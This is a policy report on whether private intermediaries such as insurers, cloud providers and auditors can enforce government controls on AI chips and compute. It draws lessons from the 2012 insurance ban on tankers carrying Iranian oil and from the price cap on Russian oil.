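# Third-party verification and insurance as levers for governing access to AI compute

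## How a private firm can enforce a public rule on computing power

Governments often rely on private firms to enforce public rules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the examples of airlines, which check passenger lists to stop unauthorised travel, and banks, which check customers' identities to stop money laundering. Such a firm is an intermediary, a third party whose service the user bound by the rule needs or whose word the regulator relies on.

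The same idea now comes up for the computing power behind artificial intelligence. A government may want a say in who trains powerful AI models, or want to keep a rival from getting the means to train them, but it cannot post an official in every data centre. In the United States, the job falls to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe an agency with a small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that even the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would be enough. They think the most workable checks are ones that private firms carry out alongside BIS. Whether private firms can do that depends a good deal on how AI companies get their computing power.

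### Chips, data centres and rented computing

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs). Operators install these chips in servers inside data centres, which are industrial buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together as a cluster. The trained model then uses more compute for every answer it gives.

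*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why regulators took an interest in the hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to supply. Big clusters use enough electricity to be hard to hide, and anyone with the right records can measure how much computing they do. Very few companies can make the chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

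Controlling chip sales is not enough for a government to control AI, because a chip's owner can rent it to someone else over the internet. Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully buys a thousand GPUs and installs them in Malaysia. A customer in Shanghai can open an account, send code and data, run a training job and download the finished model without any chip leaving the country. US regulators call this kind of cloud rental remote access. For years BIS advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). By the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were among the top ten importers of advanced US AI chips,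 according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS moved against the practice only in November 2026, with a rule whose threshold equals roughly 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Chips themselves can also be diverted. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item, or of access to it, to a user or place that the government has not authorised. Nvidia and the server makers sell partly through a few large distributors, who supply a scattered network of small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the original seller is not liable for a reseller's later actions unless it had knowledge that the reseller meant to divert the chips.

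### The firms in between

Several kinds of firm stand between the chips and the people who use them, or could be made to.

An insurer promises, for a premium, to pay for a client's losses or for the harm a client does to others. This gives it a reason to inspect the client and attach conditions to the policy. Many businesses refuse to deal with suppliers who cannot prove they are insured, so for many companies an activity nobody will insure is close to forbidden, as the Washington think tank CSIS argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

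A classification society sets technical standards for ships, surveys the ships and certifies those that meet the standards. Shipowners pay for the surveys, and insurers and governments rely on the certificates. There is no close equivalent for data centres.

An auditor checks a company's records or premises against a rule and signs a report; a testing firm does much the same for a product. In *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, McAllister (2012) uses the title phrase for arrangements in which the law makes regulated companies hire independent parties to check their compliance. This appeals to short-staffed agencies because private firms earn money from inspections. According to an essay in The Regulatory Review, Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies products for fire safety, visits factories at least four times a year, far more often than most government programmes do.

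A security consultant looks for weak points in a client's physical and digital defences and recommends fixes. The consultant's report normally goes to the client, so a regulator or insurer sees it only where a law or contract requires the client to share it.

A cloud provider runs data centres and rents out the compute. It has the most direct control of all these firms, since it can close a customer's account, and it also holds the records of what the customer used.

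A lender that finances the buildings and chips may take them as security for the loan. In lending generally, banks already watch borrowers for illegal activity that could reduce the value of the collateral, according to a review in the law journal Jotwell.

### Withholding a service and reporting evidence

An intermediary can help a regulator by withholding something the user needs or by reporting evidence of what the user is doing. Legal scholars call the first kind of intermediary a gatekeeper. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who did not commit a wrong but could have disrupted it by refusing to cooperate, such as a fraudulent company's accountants and lawyers. He contrasted them with whistleblowers, who report what they know and leave others to act.

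Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, found a similar pair of powers in the world economy. A state with authority over a central firm can use it as a chokepoint, denying its service to an adversary. The state can also use the firm's position to watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could observe everyone else. SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers, has served both purposes. US agencies used its data to trace funders of terrorist groups after September 11, 2001, and in 2012 the United States and Europe pressured it into cutting off Iranian banks, according to Lawfare. Insurance has been a source of intelligence for longer. Farrell and Newman cite the historian Harold James, who found that Britain's position as the hub of trade, finance and insurance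 gave its military planners an unusual view of where strategic goods were going.

A firm suited to withholding service may be poor at reporting to officials, and vice versa. A firm that withholds service loses a customer, and withholding works only if that customer cannot easily go elsewhere. A firm that reports can be small and replaceable, as long as every user must hire an approved firm of that kind, but its evidence must be good enough for an official to act on. Some schemes combine the two. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one in which a developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider verifies the notice before granting access to the chips.

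### Five conditions

The list below combines points from the work on gatekeepers and chokepoints into a framework for comparing cases. No single author sets out the full list.

1. The user needs the service. A buyer who needs a mortgage will take out the house insurance that the bank insists on.
2. Few firms supply it. A teenager whom the only shop in the village refuses to serve goes without beer; in a city there is another shop on the corner.
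3. The firm can see whether the user keeps the rule. A car-hire company can read the mileage but has no idea what the driver carried in the boot.
4. The firm loses something if the user breaks the rule. A bar that could forfeit its licence checks ages with some care.
5. No substitute exists outside the government's reach. Barring a gambler from every casino in the country does little if a foreign website will take the bets.

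A chokepoint is a service that users need and few can supply. Farrell and Newman argue that chokepoints arise even in a competitive economy because newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, many services become more valuable as more people use them, and firms at the centre learn faster than the rest. They exempt ordinary commodities with many suppliers. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the best-known scholars on the other side, expected dependence to run in both directions and the imbalances to shrink as new hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman think the imbalances last at least in the short to medium term, though networks may change after that.

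That last concession matters to a regulator because each use of a chokepoint gives the excluded party another reason to build a way around it. Sastry and colleagues count evasion and decoupling among the risks of governing compute. Renting compute in another jurisdiction is quicker than building an alternative. Kraakman (1998) wrote in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* that when wrongdoing is deliberate, the outcome depends heavily on how easily the wrongdoer can contract around the honest gatekeepers. One lenient supplier with enough capacity may be all the wrongdoer needs.

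A firm's ability to enforce a rule also depends on the balance of power between it and its customer. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes the outside auditor that the US Federal Trade Commission made Facebook hire. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign Facebook's reports, and Facebook could respond by switching to another auditor. A large bank that drops a small call centre for deceptive sales practices has much more power, because the call centre may not survive. A cloud provider can drop a start-up with little loss of revenue, but a leading AI developer that rents a large share of the provider's capacity has bargaining power closer to Facebook's.

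Firms vary widely in how much they can see of their clients' computing. CSIS judges that insurers cannot tell which AI models their clients run, for what purposes, or whether the safety controls that clients describe exist. Cloud providers can see more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how providers can use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to tell whether a job is large-scale training or the running of a finished model, and how much compute it used.

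A firm that is able to detect misuse may still choose not to look for it. Tuch (2017) notes in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they monitor, and may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. Heavier penalties can make this worse. Kraakman reviews legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's argument about companies that are liable for any crime their employees commit. Monitoring deters some crimes, but it also produces evidence against the company when a crime happens anyway, so the company may decide to monitor less. The same would hold for a cloud provider that was liable for every misuse of its chips. Penalising firms only for failing to take reasonable steps removes much of the problem, but leads to disputes over what was reasonable. BIS already warns exporters against "self-blinding", which includes telling sales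 staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the chips for.

Reputation can deter misconduct as a penalty would, but it sometimes fails badly. Competition among certifiers can push standards down. The Regulatory Review reports that a private food-safety auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before the company's products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. McAllister therefore wants agencies to audit private verifiers, with rules on who may serve as one and how companies choose them.

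### Where the chips are, who uses them and what for

How much an intermediary needs to see depends on the condition it is helping to enforce. A government can set conditions on the location of chips, on the end user (whoever finally uses the chips or the compute) or on the end use (what they use them for). Verifying a condition means gathering evidence of whether someone is keeping it, and this is broadly harder for the end user than for location, and harder still for the end use. Avellar and Grunewald rated ten methods by how reliably each would detect a violation. They based the ratings on their own judgement, not on trials.

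| Condition | Methods and their rated effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Location | Tracing shipping documents: low. Video inspection, by fixed camera or guided walkthrough: medium. On-site inspection, recalling random chips at short notice, measuring signal delay: high |
| End user | Checks on customers' identity and ownership: medium. Audits of those checks: medium |
| End use | Comparing declared use with the customer's line of business: low. Audits of the compute supplied to each customer: medium |

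Location is the easiest to verify because each chip has a serial number that someone can inspect in person. A verifier can also measure a chip's distance remotely, using a server at a known place. The server sends a signal, and an advanced chip can reply with hardware attestation, a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. The method does not work on chips that are still in their crates, and an operator can make the result less precise by routing traffic along a longer path.

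A supplier runs a know-your-customer check to identify the end user. The check covers who the customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. Customers can use shell companies to defeat these checks. Avellar and Grunewald recommend software that searches corporate filings for hidden owners, but its results depend on the accuracy of the filings. A check made before the sale also reveals little about who is using the chips a year later.

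End use is another matter, because the same chips can serve a drug company and a weapons programme. Computing power is much more dual-use than fissile material, or even than DNA synthesis equipment, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) observes. Quantity is the easy part. The standard unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and a cloud provider can work out a customer's total from its own logs:

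FLOP = peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of use × number of chips

A thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that rate for thirty days, perform about 10^24 FLOP. Audits of supplied compute are rated medium because such a figure can show that a customer has crossed a limit. The figure does not show what the compute was used for. An auditor can ask whether the declared work fits the customer's business, and might query a small biology laboratory with an enormous compute bill. But a well-funded adversary can set up or buy a company whose business would justify the bill. Some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may also need too little compute to stand out.

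Researchers are trying to check what work a chip is doing without reading the customer's data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses the electric current a GPU draws to check whether the chip is doing the work its operator declared. The method needs a clean recording of the declared work for comparison. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training later.

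## The 2012 ban on insuring tankers that carried Iranian oil

In 2012 the European Union and the United States tried to cut Iran's oil income to make it halt its nuclear programme. The EU could stop its own companies from buying Iranian oil, but more than half of that oil went to China, India, Japan and South Korea. European firms insured most of the ships that took it there, so from 1 July 2012 the EU barred them from covering any tanker carrying Iranian crude, wherever it was going. Iran exported less than a million barrels a day that month, against an average of 2.5 million in 2011, according to the US Energy Information Administration in *Iran's oil exports not expected to increase significantly despite recent negotiations* (2013). Exports then partly recovered as Asian buyers and their governments found other insurance for the ships.

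### Why a tanker needs liability insurance

Shipowners insure the ship itself under a hull policy and buy separate protection and indemnity (P&I) insurance to cover what they owe others, for instance after an oil spill or an injury to the crew. Most owners buy P&I insurance from a P&I club, which the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2012) describes as a non-profit mutual association whose members are the shipowners it insures.

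For tankers, an international treaty makes this insurance compulsory. The 1992 Civil Liability Convention, reprinted in IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), holds the owner liable for oil pollution even without any fault, with a few exceptions such as acts of war. An owner whose ship carries more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk must have insurance, or an equivalent such as a bank guarantee, up to the limit of that liability. The limit rises with the ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume. For ships above 5,000 tons it is:

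limit = 4.51 million + 631 × (gross tonnage − 5,000), up to a maximum of 89.77 million

The accounting unit is the International Monetary Fund's Special Drawing Right (SDR), which is worth somewhat more than a dollar. A ship reaches the maximum at about 140,000 gross tons, and the largest crude carriers are bigger than that.

The owner proves the cover with a certificate from the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. The flag state issues it after the club sends written confirmation of the cover, known as a Blue Card. West P&I's *Notice to Members No. 26 2010/2011* dates this practice back to 1975. A flag state in the convention must not let a tanker trade without this certificate. Port states must also ensure that every tanker entering or leaving their ports has cover, including ships registered in countries outside the treaty. About 160 states had joined the 1992 convention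 or its 1969 predecessor by the time of West P&I's notice, so few ports were open to an uninsured tanker.

Private contracts also push shipowners to carry insurance. In a standard clause reproduced in West P&I's *Financial Responsibility in Respect of Pollution*, the shipowner promises the charterer (the company hiring the ship) to keep the certificates in place throughout the hire. Banks that lend against ships usually insist on liability cover too, since one bad spill could bankrupt the borrower.

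### How the clubs share a large claim

The treaty limit is only a minimum, and in 2012 the clubs typically offered about $1 billion of cover for a very large crude carrier, according to Insurance Journal (2012). No club could pay that alone, so twelve of the largest clubs share big claims through an association called the International Group. It covers about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025), and in 2012 it covered about 95% of tankers.

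*Group Reinsurance Rates 2026/27* (Corrigan, 2025) sets out how large claims are currently paid. If a ship causes $600 million of damage, the owner's club pays the first $10 million and the twelve clubs share the next $90 million. Reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves, covers the remaining $500 million. The clubs buy it jointly, mostly from commercial reinsurers, though their own reinsurance company, Hydra, keeps part of the risk (International Group of P&I Clubs). This shared reinsurance covers claims up to $2.35 billion, with another $1 billion of cover above that.

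A new insurer would need the same backing to offer the same cover. When shipowners began looking for alternatives in 2012, a Chinese industry official told reporters that "no single insurance company can handle that" (Insurance Journal, *China P&I Club to Stop Indemnity Coverage for Tankers with Iran Oil*, 2012). Because the clubs shared risk, a law binding only the European clubs and reinsurers could also affect the other clubs.

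### Who had to refuse what

The EU announced the insurance ban on 23 January 2012, in the same decision as an oil import ban and a freeze on the assets of Iran's central bank, according to Steamship Mutual's *EU Iran Sanctions Updates 2011 2012*. Regulation 267/2012, of 23 March, made the oil and insurance bans binding law. Its Article 11, quoted in UK P&I Club's *EU Council Regulation 267 confirms sanctions on Iran oil transport* (2012), prohibits importing, buying or transporting Iranian crude, and insuring or reinsuring any of those activities.

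The clubs had lobbied hard against the insurance ban. They pointed out that Asian ships could still lawfully carry the oil, and argued that banning insurance for those ships would leave the victims of a spill with less protection. Their lobbying won a delay, and Article 12 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 267/2012* (2012) let liability insurance continue until 1 July.

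Once the ban took effect, European insurers had to refuse cover for any tanker carrying Iranian oil, whoever owned it and wherever it was going. European shipowners could not carry the oil. Owners elsewhere could still take it to buyers outside Europe, but they needed a non-European insurer. West P&I's *Iran Sanctions* (2012) recommended that they try state guarantee schemes, among other sources.

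EU law did not stop the International Group's non-European clubs from insuring these voyages. But a club that paid for a large spill could not have counted on recovering the money from the European clubs or the shared reinsurance. The non-European clubs therefore wrote exclusions into their own rules, as West P&I's *New European Union Measures Against Iran* (2012) explains. Even the China P&I Club, which was outside the Group, announced it would stop covering tankers carrying Iranian oil.

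U.S. law also required the president to impose at least five sanctions from a statutory list on anyone, in any country, who knowingly insured Iran's national oil company or its tanker company on or after 10 August 2012. A law enacted in January 2013 extended the threat of sanctions, from that July, to anyone who insured a much wider range of sanctioned activities.

The clubs' rules withdrew cover from any voyage that broke sanctions, whether or not the club knew about it, so the ban could work without the clubs detecting forbidden cargoes. An owner who hid the cargo would have no insurance if the ship sank. This strongly deters owners with a fleet to lose, but does little to deter those who never meant to pay for a spill. Such owners became a much larger problem with the shadow fleet, which carries sanctioned oil without Western insurance.

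The rule also caused trouble for honest owners because it covered ships' fuel. Suppliers in several ports outside Iran sold fuel blended with Iranian oil, and West P&I warned that both the shipowner and the club might be unable to tell. The regulation exempted anyone who had no reasonable cause to suspect a breach.

### What replaced the clubs

Iran's exports fell to a low of 940,000 barrels a day in July 2012, 67% below July 2011, according to Rhodium Group's *Iran Sanctions*. By December they had recovered to 1.46 million, after each of the four large Asian buyers found a way to cover the ships.

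| Buyer | Substitute | Size of cover | Imports from Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | State guarantee on top of private insurance | $7.6 billion per tanker | Just under 200,000 barrels a day by the end of 2012 |
| South Korea | Delivery on Iranian tankers | Left to Iran | Just under 200,000 barrels a day by the end of 2012 |
| China | Delivery on Iranian tankers | Iranian insurer offering $1 billion | Just under 600,000 barrels a day in December 2012 |
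| India | State-owned insurers, then mostly Iranian tankers | $50 million from India's insurers; $1 billion from the Iranian insurer | About 260,000 barrels a day, April to December 2012 |

The Indian figure is the 9.69 million tonnes that the government reported to parliament in *Import of Crude Oil* (2013), converted at 7.3 barrels per tonne. Reports differ on whether South Korea issued state guarantees. The EIA lists it among the countries that did, while Insurance Journal names Japan as the only one.

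Japan went furthest in replacing the clubs' cover. Its transport ministry (MLIT) explained in an outline of the law that without European reinsurance, pollution cover would fall below the compulsory minimum and other claims would be practically uninsured. Under the law, the Japanese P&I club still insured the first $8 million of damage, and the state covered damage above that, up to $7.6 billion. According to press reports relayed by NS Insurance, owners would pay 20 to 30 million yen a year per tanker, then about $250,000 to $375,000, and 16 tankers were expected to join in the first year. Parliament passed the bill on 20 June. A month later the supertanker Ryuho Maru was due to load 1.7 million barrels at Kharg Island, the first such cargo, according to gCaptain's *Japan Dodges Embargo, Loads Supertanker*.

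India offered much less cover. Its state-owned insurers would cover an Indian ship for $50 million of liability and another $50 million of damage to the ship itself. Claims Journal (2012) reported that the tanker Omvati Prem was due to load 85,000 tonnes of crude on these terms in mid-August. Few other Indian tankers seem to have followed. In November the petroleum ministry told parliament, in *Crude Oil Import from Iran* (2012), that Indian shipping companies had not offered vessels for Iran because they had unresolved insurance issues with the state reinsurer. The government therefore let its refiners buy oil delivered by Iran, which arranged both the ship and the insurance.

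For those deliveries Iran relied largely on Kish P&I Club, an insurer founded in 2011. Kish advertised cover of $1 billion, the same as the European clubs, but it had reinsured everything above $500,000 with an Iranian state body. Saul and Neligan (2012), in *Iran Oil Liability Fears Grow as Insurance Ban Bites*, found that many in the industry doubted Kish could pay a foreign claim at all, since sanctions kept banks from moving money out of Iran. The classification societies that certified Iran's tankers had also left, so the risk of an accident was probably rising.

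A port state that wanted the oil could accept this weaker cover. India required visiting ships to carry liability insurance, but its shipping ministry decided which insurers counted. *Insurance Cover Against Maritime Claims* (2013), given to parliament, lists Kish and a second Iranian company, Moallem, among the approved insurers. Both had short-term approvals that the ministry was extending by three months at a time. Countries along the route could not choose whether to accept the cover. After a spill off Malaysia or Singapore, international compensation funds could have paid up to 203 million SDR in total, or 750 million in a country that had joined an optional supplementary fund. Local victims and taxpayers would have borne much of the rest, as the clubs had warned when they lobbied Brussels.

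Marine insurance in 2012 strongly met two of the conditions for a chokepoint, since every tanker needed it and a single group of firms supplied nearly all of it. It was weak on substitutes, because an insurance policy is a promise to pay and a government with good credit can make that promise itself. Japan did so about five months after the EU announced the ban, and the guarantee would cost the state nothing unless a ship had an accident. Advanced chips are harder for governments to replace because they would have to build the factories first.

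These guarantees can also last. Japan's law was meant to lapse promptly once tankers could get reinsurance again, yet in March 2026 the cabinet renewed the scheme for another year, with a new base of 1.44 trillion yen for calculating the guarantee and a fee of 21 million yen (MLIT, 2026). That same month, when war-risk premiums rose sharply around the Strait of Hormuz, the United States itself announced a $20 billion state reinsurance programme for shipping (The Maritime Executive, *Trump Administration Details $20B Maritime Reinsurance to Get Oil Moving*, 2026).

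### How much of the fall was due to insurance

Iran's oil exports fell from an average of 2.4 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012, by Rhodium Group's count. The insurance ban applied for only half of 2012, and other measures were also pushing exports down.

Europe's own embargo accounts for a large part of the fall in Iran's exports. EU countries bought between 550,000 and 600,000 barrels a day in 2011, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Iran's oil exports*, and began cutting back in the spring of 2012. Rhodium Group estimates that European purchases fell 78% that year. That is roughly 450,000 barrels a day, or about half of Iran's total loss. The embargo barred these buyers from importing the oil even if the tankers were insured.

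The United States was meanwhile pressing Asian buyers to import less Iranian oil. From 28 June 2012 it threatened financial sanctions on anyone who settled oil trades through Iran's central bank, and exempted only countries that had "significantly reduced" their purchases. The exemptions lasted six months, and each renewal required a further cut. Japan bought 40% less Iranian oil in 2012 than in 2011 and South Korea 36% less, but both would have had to cut their purchases even if European insurers had kept covering the tankers. China bought 21% less in 2012 than in 2011, but its purchases were 4% higher in the second half of 2012, when the insurance ban applied, than in the first.

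The effect of the insurance ban is clearest in the summer months. Japan already had an exemption from the new US sanctions in March, so those sanctions do not easily explain why its purchases fell sharply in July. Officials from the refiners and the trade ministry told gCaptain that purchases fell because the refiners did not know, when they planned their July cargoes, whether the state guarantee would be ready. The size of the drop is uncertain. Rhodium Group records no Japanese imports that month, while finance ministry data in Insurance Journal show about 127,000 barrels a day, roughly half the level of a year earlier.

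Exports rose by about 520,000 barrels a day between July and December, although the European embargo and the American bank sanctions were still in force. Replacement insurance most likely explains much of this recovery. Some of it may have happened because buyers had also needed time to arrange payment, since the bank sanctions began only three days before the insurance ban. Half a million barrels a day is therefore a high estimate of what the ban temporarily held back.

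Any lasting effect on exports is harder to find in the figures. Indian refiners remained short of suitable ships, and one, Mangalore Refinery, bought cargoes from Oman to fill the gap. According to EIA, the ban also began to affect refineries in April 2013, because European insurers concluded that they could not cover a plant that processed Iranian crude. Iran's exports averaged only 1.1 million barrels a day over the first nine months of that year, but in February the United States had also begun requiring buyers to keep their payments in accounts that Iran could spend only on goods and services from the buyer's country, which made every sale worth less to Iran.

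Official reviews disagree about how much the insurance measures mattered. The EIA called them "particularly effective" because they forced Asian customers to halt imports for a time, The Maritime Executive (2013) reported. A Congressional Research Service summary published by the United States Institute of Peace attributes the drop to the EU embargo and to buyers' efforts to avoid American sanctions, and does not mention insurance. The Government Accountability Office compared Iran with similar oil exporters and found that Iran's oil revenue fell by 18% from 2010 to 2012, while theirs rose by 50%. That comparison captures the combined effect of all the sanctions and any economic mismanagement by Iran, so it cannot isolate the effect of the insurance ban.

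The EU suspended the ban for six months from 20 January 2014 as part of an interim nuclear deal, and Japanese buyers prepared to go back to private insurers, according to Reuters' *Japan oil buyers to move back to private insurance* (2014). The EIA did not expect Iran to sell much more oil as a result. The deal left the limits on purchases in place, and many of the buyers were already using other insurers.

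## The price cap on Russian oil

The 2012 insurance ban aimed to keep Iranian oil off the market. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments wanted to cut Russia's oil income while keeping its oil on the market. From 5 December 2022, they therefore allowed Western firms to insure, finance and carry Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. This meant insurers needed to know a cargo's price as well as its origin. Insurers do not normally learn the price, and in 2024 their association told a British government inquiry that the cap was becoming unenforceable.

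### From a ban on services to a cap on price

Before the cap, Western firms served more than 80% of Russia's seaborne oil exports (Cardoso, Salant and Daubanes, *The Dynamics of Evasion*, 2025). In May 2022 the EU agreed to ban its firms from serving any of them. But Russia was producing about 11% of the world's oil, and buyers cut their consumption only slightly when prices rise, so governments feared that the ban would send prices soaring worldwide. The United States proposed the cap instead. After a long argument over the level, the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies, the EU and Australia agreed on $60 a barrel for crude. Caps on refined products followed on 5 February 2023, at $100 for expensive products such as diesel and petrol and $45 for cheap ones such as fuel oil (West P&I, *Price Cap on Crude and Petroleum Cargoes from Russia*).

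The cap directly bound firms from the coalition, not Russia or its customers. A Russian company could still sell to India at any price if no coalition firm took part in the shipment. OFAC (2023), the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, lists six services that count as taking part: trading, financing, shipping, insurance, ship registration and customs brokering. It leaves out classification, inspection, refuelling and pilotage.

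The capped price excludes freight and insurance, which are charged separately at what OFAC calls commercially reasonable rates. The cap stops applying when the oil clears customs outside Russia, unless someone ships it out again unrefined. An Indian refinery could thus turn capped crude into diesel, which no longer counted as Russian, and use Western services to export it at the market price.

### Who sees the price and who signs for it

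Only the buyer and seller of a cargo can be sure what it cost. The coalition therefore sorted firms into three tiers by how much access they usually have to price information, and asked each tier for different evidence.

| Tier | Firms | Access to the price | Evidence they must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oil traders and brokers | See it in ordinary business | Invoices, contracts or receipts, with freight and insurance itemised |
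| 2 | Banks financing a particular cargo, ship agents, customs brokers | Can sometimes ask for it | Price documents where practicable, otherwise a signed attestation |
| 3 | Shipowners, P&I clubs, other insurers | Do not normally see it | A signed attestation for each loading |
| 3 | Reinsurers | Do not normally see it | A policy clause that excludes trade in breach of sanctions |

A price-cap attestation is a signed statement that the oil was sold at or below the cap. OFAC's sample wording lets the signer confirm either that it has seen price information or that someone else has given it a signed attestation. A shipowner can sign because the charterer signed, and the charterer may have signed because the trader did, so all of these attestations depend on an invoice held by the trader.

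OFAC offers a safe harbour, meaning protection from penalties, to a firm that reasonably relied on an attestation and kept its records for five years, unless the firm knew or had reason to know that the attestation was false. *UK Maritime Services Ban and Oil Price Cap Industry Guidance*, from the British Treasury's sanctions office, OFSI, offers much the same protection. Whoever signed the false attestation remains liable. British firms need the safe harbour because OFSI can fine a company up to £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater, without showing that the company knew about the breach.

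If a customer refuses to provide the papers, the insurer should generally stop serving it and tell the authorities. But OFSI does not expect an insurer to cancel a tanker's cover mid-ocean. The ship may sail to a port first, because an uninsured tanker full of oil could endanger the coasts it passes.

Without a safe harbour, many insurers would probably have refused all Russian cargoes, and the cap would have become the services ban that the coalition was trying to avoid. But the safe harbour also meant that an insurer lost little when a trader lied, unless the lie was obvious, so an insurer with complete paperwork had no strong reason to check whether it was true.

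The coalition tightened its paperwork requirements in February 2024. OFAC had revised its guidance and the EU had amended its regulation in December, and OFAC gave firms until 19 February to comply. P&I clubs could no longer rely on a general clause in the insurance policy and had to collect an attestation within 30 days of every loading. Under OFSI's rules, a ship-to-ship transfer of oil starts a new voyage. Insurers and shipowners also gained the right to ask for an itemised list of freight, insurance and other charges, because inflated charges can hide an oil price above the cap. The change tied each attestation to a particular ship and date, which made a false one easier to prosecute, but insurers still did not see the sale itself.

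### One cargo from the Baltic to India

Suppose that in March 2024 a London trading firm buys 700,000 barrels of crude at a Russian Baltic port for $58 a barrel, to sell to a refinery in India. It hires a Greek-owned tanker whose liability insurance comes from a P&I club in London.

The trader files the $40.6 million invoice with separate bills for freight and insurance. Before the tanker loads, the trader signs one attestation for the bank financing the purchase and another for the shipowner. Within 30 days of loading, the shipowner gives the club its own attestation. The club's reinsurers receive nothing about this voyage because they rely on the exclusion clause in their contract. The trader also reports the contract to OFSI within 40 days. When the tanker arrives, the refinery pays $58 a barrel plus, say, $9 for freight and insurance, or $46.9 million in all. Once the oil clears customs,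 the cap no longer applies to it.

Now suppose that the trader is based outside the coalition and the real price was $75. The shipowner and the club receive papers with the same wording. If the club asks for the itemised costs, the request goes back up the chain to the trader who lied. The trader has no duty to report to OFSI, and the $17 that it left out is worth $11.9 million on this cargo. OFSI can pass what it learns to the Foreign Office, which may consider sanctions, but British law has most trouble reaching the trader, the only party that knows the price.

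A club could become suspicious by reading market reports. West P&I tells its members that clubs must withdraw cover if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a false attestation, or if somebody resells the cargo above the cap during the voyage. But a published price is an average of many deals, so a club that sees Russian crude quoted at $75 cannot tell whether a particular cargo sold for $58.

### The insurers' verdict

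The International Group of P&I clubs criticized the cap in a submission to the British inquiry. About 800 tankers had left its members' cover for the shadow fleet, Insurance Journal reported. The clubs could not check whether traders kept to the cap, and compliance was doubtful because published prices for Urals, Russia's main export crude, had been far above $60 for months while the oil continued to move. The Group complained that its members "should not be expected to be an extended arm of enforcement". It predicted that further duties would drive more ships away, and it wanted the G7 to talk to China and India, the main buyers.

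The clubs had an interest in saying this, because they lost premiums whenever a tanker left their cover and each new duty took staff time. But governments had conceded that insurers do not see prices by placing them in the tier of firms that don't. The clubs had also lost business. Those in the International Group covered 16% of Russian cargoes in April 2024, the lowest share since at least the start of 2023, according to Bloomberg's shipping data.

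The cap thus failed because prices were hard to see, as well as because substitutes were available. An insurer in 2012 could often establish that a tanker had called at an Iranian terminal, because ships are large and ports keep records, but a price leaves no such trace. It is similarly hard to see what rented computing is used for.

### What the cap did to the price of Russian oil

Russia's revenue from crude and refined products in February 2023 was 43% below its level of January 2022, and officials cited a fall of about 40% as early evidence that the cap was working. Kilian, Rapson and Schipper (2024) attributed little of the fall to the cap in *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

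Russia's oil revenue fell only 15% between November and December 2022, when the cap began, and much of the decline came before that. World oil prices had dropped in the second half of the year, and many Western buyers had stopped taking Russian oil months before the law required it. In the year after the invasion, Russia exported at least as much crude as before but sold it more cheaply, mostly to India, which by March 2023 was importing nearly three times as much Russian crude by sea as China.

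In March 2023 the discount on Russia's Urals crude, relative to the world price, was $32 a barrel wider than in January 2022. Shipping costs accounted for nearly half of the increase. Cargoes that had once crossed the Baltic now had to reach India, and the longer voyages made tankers scarce, which raised the cost per mile. Using a model of world supply and demand, the economists found that a modest amount of Indian bargaining power would be enough to explain the other $17, since Russia had few other customers able to take so much oil.

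Both causes follow from the embargo, which would have pushed Russian oil towards Asia with or without a cap. In the first half of 2023 the price at Russia's western ports was below $60, so enforcing the cap would have changed nothing. In the second half the average price there rose above $60, and at Pacific ports it had been above $60 all year. These higher prices show that the cap was not holding the price down, but they were not in themselves violations, because ships without Western services could carry the oil lawfully.

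Others had suggested that Russian companies declared a low price for the oil and recovered the rest by overcharging for transport. Kilian and colleagues found no direct evidence of this. They added that overcharging would not explain why the declared price fell so far below $60, since a seller who only wanted Western insurance could have declared $59.

Their $17 estimate is less certain than the shipping cost because it is what remained after they subtracted transport, and they call their evidence for India's bargaining power tentative. Data on Russian sales are also limited. But the main conclusion depends little on the $17 estimate, because a $60 cap cannot explain a price well below $60.

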